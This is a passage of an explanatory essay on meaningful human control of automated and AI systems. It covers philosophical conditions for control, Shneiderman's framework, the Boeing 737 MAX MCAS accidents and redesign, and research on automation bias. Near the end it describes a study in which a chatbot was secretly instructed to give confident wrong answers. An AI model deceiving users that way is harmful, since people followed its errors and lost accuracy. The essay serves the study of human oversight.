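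A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for military advantage. She has meaningful control of the weapon because it does what she wants and she knows what she is doing. She is also guilty of a war crime. So meaningful control cannot replace rules about what people may do with a system.

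### Four properties for engineers

An engineer cannot do much with an instruction to "track human moral reasons". *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, tries to make tracking more specific for cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), by a Delft team of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, proposes four properties intended to apply to any AI system. It illustrates them with a car that drives itself under supervision and software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

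The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Carmakers define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car's automation is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system morally ought to operate. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but hitting people is outside its moral domain. For the hiring software, the moral domain includes both the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. These may conflict, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the domain's boundaries will stay blurred.

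People and machines should also have *compatible representations* of the task and of each other's abilities. A driver is in danger if they believe the car is steering when its software has left the steering to them. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the software all need to use the same definition of "teamwork" or "creativity", which is harder to achieve.

Another property concerns *ability, authority and responsibility*, in a rule taken from the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues:

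ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Billings and Dekker argued that nobody can be responsible without authority. And authority is worth little without the ability to use it. A manager may have the final say over whom to hire, but she cannot exercise that authority if she receives scores without explanations and signs whatever list the software produces. Ability also depends on time and equipment. A car that alerts its driver at the last second reduces even a skilled driver's ability to control it.

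The last property is a set of *explicit links* between what the system does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Investigators should also be able to readily trace any outcome to the human decisions that led to it, which requires records of decisions about design and policy as well as use. A responsible person can exist without anyone being able to identify them, so this property may ask for more than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge.

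### Four designs for a pain pump

Shneiderman's best worked example is a device that gives pain medication to patients after surgery, with severe cancer or in hospice care. He describes one design for each quadrant:

- A simple drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals. Automation and human control are both low.
- An automated pump chooses the doses itself, according to the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. The sensors do not assess how much pain the patient feels.
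- A patient-controlled pump gives a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger. An interlock blocks further doses for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and limits the total dose over periods of 1 to 4 hours.
- A combined pump keeps the trigger, but uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose for the patient and the disease, and to prevent overdoses. It explains to patients how it works and why there are limits. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and review the logs.

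Shneiderman recommends the combined pump, which is in the upper right. The lockout and dose limits belong to the patient-controlled pump, which he classes as low in automation.

The lockout spaces out the doses, allowing at most 10 an hour if it lasts 6 minutes and at most 6 an hour if it lasts 10. The total limit stops a patient from taking the maximum hour after hour. If the total limit is 20 doses in four hours and the lockout is 6 minutes, a patient who squeezes the trigger at every opportunity will reach the limit in just under two hours. For about the next two hours, the trigger will do nothing, however bad the pain is. Shneiderman still counts this as high human control, presumably because a patient without any limit could take a fatal overdose.

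Tracking and tracing reveal other differences between the pumps. The relevant human reasons include the patient's wish for relief and the doctor's concern that too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing. The automated pump fails to track the patient's reason because it doesn't measure pain. The patient-controlled pump does better, since a patient in more pain will squeeze more often. But it tracks squeezes rather than pain itself, so it responds the same way when a worried relative squeezes the trigger for a sleeping patient. The example of the husky in the snow showed the same problem. The interlock tracks the doctor's reason only roughly, because it responds to the time and the total dose, not to the patient's breathing. The combined pump could track both reasons better if its software has learned to respond to the right things.

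Tracing is easier for the patient-controlled pump, because the doctor or nurse who sets an 8-minute lockout can understand exactly what it does and knows who will be blamed if it is wrong. With the combined pump, the engineers may know the dosing software's weaknesses but assume that clinicians are watching, and the clinicians may accept responsibility but trust the software too much, as in the case of the programmers and the commanders. So the combined pump, which does best on Shneiderman's axes, could be the one that nobody meaningfully controls, unless the hospital trains somebody to understand both the software and their own responsibility for it.

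The engineers' four properties suggest further requirements for the hospital. Shneiderman mentions problems with young and old patients, so the pump's moral domain should specify which patients may use it. A patient whose trigger does nothing may conclude that the pump is broken, and Shneiderman's explanations would correct that representation. A control-centre nurse with authority over 300 pumps may be unable to notice trouble at one of them, and if so, it would be wrong to make her responsible for all 300. To link the pump's actions to people, the hospital should record who chose each limit and who approved the dosing software.

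### Measuring control

None of these accounts includes an agreed way to measure control, and Shneiderman lists objective measures as work still to do. Without them, people can rate the same product's level of control differently. Shneiderman describes spell checking as carefully designed to preserve the user's control. But *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, gives a word processor with a spell-checker as an example of low control when explaining his framework.

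One recent attempt puts a number on control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores a state's control of a cyber weapon on five dimensions: how well the state understands the weapon (U), whether it can predict the weapon's actions (P), whether it can override them in real time (O), whether it has time to intervene (T) and whether it can audit decisions afterwards (A). With the paper's illustrative weights, the score is

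0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Override has the largest weight because the EU's AI Act and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross both emphasise the power to stop a system. The paper also cites a study in which panels from the military, foreign policy, campaign groups and industry most often chose human oversight, predictability and accountability as important values for autonomous weapons. These findings support the choice of dimensions but do not show how much weight each should have. The paper acknowledges that it found no published basis for the weights.

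Adding the dimensions together is probably a bigger problem than the choice of weights, because a weighted sum lets strength in one dimension make up for a complete lack of another. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1, a weapon that its owners can stop and audit, with plenty of time, but can neither understand nor predict scores 0.50. A weapon that they understand and predict perfectly but cannot stop or audit also scores 0.50. These situations are very different, and many people would say that neither weapon is under meaningful control. Under the engineers' rule about ability, authority and responsibility, no amount of authority makes up for a lack of ability. Using the lowest of the five numbers as the score would be closer to that rule and would give both weapons zero.

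Liu and Xu avoid numbers and sort tasks by risk. They would let AI decide alone on routine work such as data entry, require human supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and leave the final decision to people for high risks such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons. This is easy to apply, but it returns to a single scale on which more human control means less automation. It also conflicts with Shneiderman's region for fast action. An implantable defibrillator is as high-risk as a surgical robot, but it may have to act while its wearer is unconscious and can't make the final decision.

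A defender of the concept can reply that it does not need one measure for every system. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), which applies meaningful human control to generative AI, argues that what counts as meaningful depends on the context. A user who can rewrite a prompt, regenerate a picture or reject it has some control, but may or may not have enough to be the author. A hospital choosing between two pain pumps has a narrower question. It could test how often staff notice a wrong dose in time to correct it, and whether they can predict what the pump will do next. The results would help the hospital choose, even though nobody could use them to compare a pump with a missile.

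### When there is no time to act

Shneiderman's critics can use his own examples against him. If airbags leave no time for human control, they cannot combine high automation with high human control, and the old trade-off between the two applies whenever a machine has to act faster than a person can.

Shneiderman wrote in 2020 that high levels of both human control and automation are possible, and that combining them is often but not always the right goal. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* makes a stronger claim. It describes the two axes as "independent", which suggests that designers can raise automation as far as they like without affecting control. This is false for fast machines, whose speed reduces human control. Control and automation can still be worth separating even if one often falls as the other rises, just as height and weight need two scales even though tall people tend to be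 heavier. Control may also fall for reasons other than speed, since people tend to lose track of what a machine is doing as it becomes more reliable.

The claim gets harder to defend when "automation" comes to mean "autonomy". *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) presents Shneiderman's framework with AI autonomy as the second axis, and Shneiderman often writes "automation/autonomy" as if the two were the same. A washing machine can be fully automated and do exactly what its owner selected, but giving a machine more autonomy takes some choices away from people, even if they keep control of the important ones.

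Shneiderman could also reply, as he does about aircraft, that people control an airbag over a longer period. They decide when it should inflate, test it, collect crash data and improve the next version. That is real control, but the engineers have it rather than the driver. A product's place on his diagram therefore depends on who is in control and over what period. An airbag is in the lower right for the driver and higher up for the manufacturer. Specifying both details makes the diagram more useful, but each product then no longer has a single position.

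### Control without an operator

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven face nearly the opposite complaint, that their conditions are too easy to meet. A system can satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of designers or legislators, so it could pass with nobody operating or even watching it. Article 36 would not call that control of a weapon, because it requires an operator to start each attack. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, also insist that a person must decide on each attack close to when it happens.

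Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control does not require anyone to be close in space or time, and that future weapons with a high level of autonomy could in principle be under meaningful human control. They think the robots of 2018 would not qualify if they attacked without supervision in a disorderly environment. They also reject the view that good procedures for choosing targets are enough, because tracing requires commanders who actually understand the machine, and a rule requiring them to understand it does not ensure that they do.

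Tracing therefore excludes many systems that run without an operator. But as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven formulate it, the condition requires a person who understands the system and their own responsibility, not a person who can stop it. A machine that nobody could switch off might meet both conditions if it tracked the right reasons and one engineer understood it and accepted the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want more than this, since they write that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. They also present their two conditions as necessary and do not say that they are sufficient.

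The engineers' rule that people need both ability and authority would fill the gap and probably belongs in the definition. A robotaxi company would then have meaningful control of its driverless cars only if it met three conditions. The cars would have to respond to the rules of the road and to the people around them. Someone at the company would have to understand the software's limits and accept responsibility for the software. That person, or someone they could reach in time, would have to be able to take the cars off the road.

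## How is the principle built into automated systems?

In 2007 Shneiderman asked designers of autonomous systems to provide monitoring, control and logging. Monitoring helps people anticipate what a system will do, control lets them intervene, and logging helps others hold someone to account and improve the design. For example, before a company can take its robotaxis off the road, somebody there has to notice that something is wrong and have a way to stop the cars. To prevent a repeat, they also need to find out what happened.

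A system can have all of these features and still fail. The Boeing 737 MAX had switches that could stop its faulty software, as well as alerts and flight recorders, but two of the aircraft crashed within five months. Official investigators have explained in detail how this happened.

### The software on the 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. In a review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains that these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual situations, such as close to a stall. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column feel heavier.

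According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation board, the original software worked like this:

1. It became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and one sensor measured too high an angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
2. It moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, for about ten seconds at first on the accident flights.
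3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the sensor reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, the software moved the stabilizer again.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the sensors differed by 59 degrees. MCAS activated four times in the six-minute flight, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

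### Visible state and intent

People can anticipate a machine more easily if it displays what it is doing and what it will do next. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argue that members of a team, whether people or machines, must be able to observe, understand and predict what the others are doing. One of them, David Woods, calls machines that do not give people the signals they need "strong silent automation". Bradshaw and colleagues consider it even more dangerous if a machine cannot respond to human direction when something goes wrong. Machines should therefore be both observable and directable. This argument is based on experience rather than experiments, but many accidents support it.

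Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes an example from Strasbourg in 1992. The crew of an Airbus A320 wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had selected a mode that made the aircraft descend at 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the intended rate at a normal approach speed. The displays for the two modes looked very similar, and the pilots did not notice the error in time.

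The number of modes is part of the difficulty. Gawron also reports that Vakil and Hansman counted the possible paths through the automation of several Boeing aircraft and found the changes between modes extremely complex. The 93 pilots they surveyed identified the same changes as problematic. Clearer displays can help, but reducing the number of modes would probably help more.

On the 737 MAX, a wheel beside the pilots turned whenever the stabilizer moved. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a fault from the turning wheel, the heavier control column or the change in flight path. But the MAX and its predecessor also had an ordinary trim system that moved the stabilizer automatically in manual flight, so a wheel turning by itself did not necessarily indicate a fault. Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Indonesia's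 chief investigator confirmed, in a statement quoted by the Las Vegas Review-Journal, that the manual and crew training left out MCAS, so pilots could not compare its behaviour with what they expected of it.

### Previews and small, reversible actions

Direct manipulation, the style of interaction used on the computer desktop, also lets users act on what the display shows. Each action is small, shows its result at once and can be undone. In a photo editor, for example, the picture gets brighter as the user drags a slider, and one click restores the original. The user can anticipate the result by watching it develop, and a mistake does almost no harm.

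In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman suggests that a good control panel can make explanations unnecessary. A loan applicant could change the amount and watch the software's decision change, instead of reading afterwards why it rejected the application.

Direct manipulation works less well when an action is irreversible, such as sending a payment to a fraudster, or when its effects are delayed or out of sight. It also helps little when a machine makes thousands of decisions that nobody has time to preview, which was Maes's reason for delegating.

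Undoing an action also achieves little if the machine keeps repeating it. The trim switches on the 737 MAX let pilots reverse any single MCAS command, but releasing the switches reset the software and started a five-second wait before the next command. Each command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, so the error accumulated if pilots only partly reversed each one. Suppose a command moves the stabilizer 10 units and the pilot reverses 8 of them. After five rounds, the stabilizer is 10 units out of place. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain reversed only part of the first command.

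### Limits and interlocks

Limits and interlocks reduce the need for people to anticipate problems or intervene, so they suit dangers that designers understand in advance. They fail when the designers' assumptions are false.

Airbags are an example of an automated system that was changed to give people more control. Shneiderman cites estimates that early airbags saved 1,500 to 2,500 lives a year in the United States but may have killed 25 to 50 children a year by inflating in low-speed crashes. Manufacturers then improved the airbags and let drivers change the settings when a child was in the passenger seat.

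MCAS had too few limits. The FAA found that its commands could add up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the control column alone.

Aircraft makers disagree about how strictly automation should limit the pilot. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Billings reported that by 1991 some new airliners had envelope protection, which prevents pilots from flying outside a predetermined range. In normal operation, an Airbus A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees even if the pilot holds the stick fully to one side. Pulling the stick fully back will not stall the aircraft or load the wings with more than 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. Boeing chose softer limits for its 777. The control wheel becomes harder to turn beyond a bank of 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

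The advantage of a hard limit is clearest when an aircraft is about to hit a mountain. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back and climb steeply without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling. The limit prevents a stall, which no airline pilot wants, and makes all the pilot's other options safer to use.

The argument for soft limits is that a pilot may need to risk damaging the aircraft to save it. The China Airlines 747 that Billings used as a warning fell about 30,000 feet, and its crew recovered by putting a load of about five times its weight on the wings. It landed safely but was badly damaged. A hard limit of 2.5 times its weight might have prevented that recovery, but envelope protection might also have prevented the roll that led to the dive.

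Envelope protection also depends on sensors. In 2008, false angle-of-attack readings caused the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push its nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. A year later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, also an A330, which disabled its protection against stalling. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic.

Accident rates cannot easily show which approach is better, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many other ways. But hard limits show that a good design can restrict what people do with the controls and still serve their purposes. In the Delft philosophers' terms, stall protection may track a frightened pilot's reasons better than the pilot's own control inputs do, if the sensors are working.

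### Override and safe stopping

An override lets a person stop or replace what a machine is doing. People have to know it exists, recognise when to use it and be able to reach it. The system must also be safe afterwards. A lift can stop between floors without hurting anyone, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so the crew must be able to control it after they stop the automation.

The override on the 737 MAX was a pair of switches that disconnected the stabilizer's motor. They worked the day before the Lion Air crash, on the aircraft's previous flight, when the same faulty sensor activated MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that a third pilot, in the spare seat on the flight deck, realised what was happening and told the crew what to do. The captain disconnected the motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost immediately and disconnected it again.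 The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive instructing pilots to use the switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and, judging by the recorder data, used them. But MCAS had already left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, and the switches disconnected the pilots' electric trim along with the software, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief uses of the electric trim, which suggests the motor was working again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. A separate switch for MCAS would have let the crew stop the software and keep the electric trim they needed to recover.

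When an override only partly succeeds, the person and the machine can apply opposing control inputs. Gawron describes an accident at Nagoya in which the pilots accidentally selected a mode for abandoning the landing, which trims the aircraft to climb. Thinking they had switched it off, they pushed the nose down to continue their approach, but the aircraft kept pitching up until it stalled.

### Alerts and time to act

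Alerts tell people when to intervene, and they can work very well. In 1975, airliners began to carry devices that warn crews when they are approaching the ground. Billings reports that accidents in which crews flew aircraft under their control into the ground then declined sharply. But pilots also came to rely on warnings that designers had intended as a backup. In accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently had not checked that the aircraft were set up correctly for take-off, and the warning devices failed.

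Designers may also build a system that suppresses an alert at the wrong moment. On the DC-9, the warning for wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, did not operate for seven seconds while the flaps were moving. In 1994, a DC-9 crashed at Charlotte after meeting severe wind shear while its flaps were moving.

Someone who takes over from a machine has to detect the failure, work out what is wrong and then act. The handover is safe only if

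time available > time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act

Following FAA guidance, Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but it did not reproduce the sensor failure. On the real flights, that failure also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that the crews "lacked tools to identify the most effective response".

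An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have been more useful to the pilots. Boeing had intended this alert to be standard on every 737 MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

Three of the four pilots had long experience on the 737, so inexperience is not a good explanation for the crews' difficulties. The Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours, his first officer for more than 4,200 and the Ethiopian captain for more than 5,500. The Ethiopian first officer, with 207 hours, was new to the aircraft.

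### Logs and flight recorders

Shneiderman wants the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot. The log would let investigators reconstruct a failure and find out who should answer for it. Designers could also compare hundreds of logs to find patterns, including near misses.

Flight recorder data helped the FAA decide to ground the 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash. The agency compared data from the Lion Air recorder with satellite data from the Ethiopian flight and evidence from its wreckage, and found a possible common cause.

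The Lion Air crash followed a near miss that nobody acted on. After the aircraft landed safely the day before, its captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts in the maintenance log, but not the stick shaker or the switches that had solved the problem. The flight recorder contained the missing information, but the next crew took off without knowing it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that Indonesian investigators counted the incomplete entries among nine contributing factors. A log can prevent accidents only if someone who understands it reads it and can act before the system runs again.

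### What the redesign changed

The 737 MAX returned to service after a review that took the FAA more than 22 months. The main changes were these:

| | Original aircraft | Redesigned aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | MCAS used one sensor | It compares two and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | It could activate again after each correction by the pilots | It activates once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
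| Limit | Its commands could add up beyond what the column could counter | It stops while the column alone can still control the aircraft |
| Alert | The sensor disagreement message depended on an optional display | The message is standard |
| Computer faults | One very rare fault required quick action by the pilots | The flight computers detect and shut down faulty commands |
| Pilots' knowledge | The manual and training left out MCAS | Pilots receive special training and eight new or revised procedures |

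Shneiderman treats MCAS as excessive automation by designers who believed it could not fail. According to the NTSB, however, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake and classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and correct the problem. So Boeing relied too much on human control as well as on the software.

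The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure. Most of the changes therefore restrict the software or stop it from acting on bad data. Pilots have more control of the redesigned aircraft partly because it depends less on them intervening quickly.

### Testing, safety culture and oversight

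In Shneiderman's essay, the engineering team, the company's management and independent overseers divide the job of making sure that these features are present and work.

He wants engineers to test their software and data thoroughly and to build in logs and explanations. Boeing tested a safety feature in simulators and still missed the problem. The industry had known about this weakness since at least 2002, when a joint study with the FAA found that no methods were available for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but was concerned that certification still did not require them.

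In Shneiderman's scheme, managers create a safety culture by showing their own commitment to safety, paying for staff and training, and reporting every failure and near miss. By contrast, JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing among the main themes of the House investigation. Pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect the production schedule. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That objection matters more for the report's claims about Boeing's culture than for the technical faults, which accident investigators had already identified.

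Independent oversight failed too. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the original certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself needed repair. For the redesign, the FAA made all the compliance findings itself and brought in outside experts who had played no part in the original certification to review the changes. European regulators carried out their own extended review of the design rather than simply accepting the result, and EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) summarises that review.

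Shneiderman's model for independent oversight is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board told the US Senate that it does not set operating standards or certify aircraft. It can therefore criticise a regulator's decisions without having made them. All seven recommendations in its 2019 report on the Boeing 737 MAX went to the Federal Aviation Administration. But the board cannot force anyone to adopt its advice, and it usually starts work after an accident.

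Accident boards also avoid assigning blame. Indonesia's board, the KNKT, states in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that it does not intend its findings to imply blame or liability. Leaving liability to the courts can help a board discover what went wrong, because people are likely to speak more openly to investigators who are not trying to punish them.

Shneiderman likes the idea of a National Algorithms Safety Board for AI, but thinks it is more realistic to give existing agencies more capacity to investigate serious failures in the industries they oversee. He also recommends public collections of incident reports, which could reveal recurring problems that no single company sees.

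### Do companies follow the guidelines?

The evidence on whether companies follow human-centered guidelines is indirect. For *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023) reviewed 125 publications, selected from more than 200 that had appeared since 2018. They report that many guidelines are too abstract to use, that projects apply them inconsistently, and that specialists in human-centered design join projects too late or not at all. But they did not inspect companies, so they cannot say how many comply. They were also proposing their own method, which gave them some reason to emphasise the shortcomings of current practice.

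Incident counts do not settle the question either. Xu and colleagues cite a database in which AI abuse incidents have increased 26-fold since 2012. AI use also grew enormously over that time, so incidents could have become more common even if companies were designing their products more carefully.

Xu and colleagues propose turning each broad principle into guidelines for a particular field, and then into measurable requirements. "Human control" of a car might become a requirement that the driver can stop it within two seconds of deciding to. An inspector could check this much more easily than a general promise of control. But a precise requirement can still rest on a wrong assumption about people, such as Boeing's three-second assumption.

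## Can people exercise the control they are given?

Many automated systems, unlike the redesigned 737 MAX, still depend heavily on a person to watch them and step in quickly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes people worse at this. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, but researchers have since tested much of her argument on students, airline pilots and users of chatbots.

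### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so operators are left with the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge calls monitoring an automated process "an impossible task" for a human operator. The company installed the computer because it controls the process better than a person does, yet it asks a person to check that the computer is working properly. If the computer weighs more variables than the operator can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check each decision in time and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

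Taking over from an automated system requires practice. When experienced operators change the setting of a process, they make few adjustments and it moves smoothly to the new level. Beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. An expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may be a beginner again. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

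She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were there to stop them. Running the plant manually kept those operators in practice.

### Attention, awareness and skill

Supervisors can lose control of a machine in several ways. These often occur together but have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

People cannot stay vigilant for long when they watch a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge puts the limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950. Alarms can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Factories traditionally made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

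Operators can also be alert and still not know what the machine is doing. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Automation can hide a problem by compensating for it until it no longer can, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines 747 that Billings used as a warning.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how this loss of awareness affects people's ability to take over. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on rules, then made the system fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that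 people were passively receiving information instead of working things out. This supports Billings's corollary that an operator must be involved to command.

Skills fade over a longer period. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned the process by running it manually, and that the next generation would never learn it. The same thing may be happening in medicine. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research by Budzyń and colleagues on endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera. The research suggests that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at diagnosis without it.

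### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can affect someone who is alert and well informed and has kept up their skills. Skitka and two colleagues published a well-known experiment on it in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details.

Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

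Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these misses errors of omission. Students with the aid made even more errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If each of those 12 had mattered twice as much as an ordinary event, the students would have done better without the aid. In aviation or medicine, the rare failures can easily matter much more than that.

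The students on average guessed that the aid was about 82 percent reliable, when it was 94 percent reliable, so too much faith in its accuracy does not explain the errors. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and careless students may have reported this feeling afterwards as an excuse.

A larger experiment gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, that was randomly right or wrong. They changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the people least familiar with AI changed 19 percent of their answers, moderately familiar people up to 29 percent, and the most familiar 22 percent. A little knowledge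 of AI may therefore make people more suggestible than none. People who had failed every practice question switched on AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores. However, changing an answer was not always a mistake, and the participants were members of the public, not soldiers.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave, at the University of Pennsylvania, studied what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. They used questions whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to confidently give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one.

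The first experiment included 359 people. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those with access to it scored 71.0 percent when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They opened the chatbot for slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

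Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which seems a little harsh. Chatbots are usually right about simple arithmetic, so it is reasonable to trust one on a question like this, and the participants did not know somebody had rigged the chatbot. The students in the flight simulator had less of an excuse, because they knew the gauges were always right.

In a second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and some had only 30 seconds per question. People who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3 percent) as without it (74.6 percent). Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and finding the right one, with a margin of error from almost no effect to nearly tenfold. People in a hurry could still reject the chatbot's answer, but they were less likely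 to replace it with a correct one. A pilot who disconnects a faulty system without time to work out what to do next has a similar problem.

### Are people and AI better together?

If people add their own mistakes to the machine's, it might be better to let one or the other decide alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combinations.

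The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The result depended on who was better to begin with:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Both rows come from the same researchers, using the same design. Across all the experiments, when people were better than the AI, people working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

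Some arithmetic shows how demanding that judgment is. Suppose an AI system is right with probability *p*. A person who reviews its answers spoils a fraction *a* of the right ones and corrects a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. The review improves accuracy only if

b / a > p / (1 − p)

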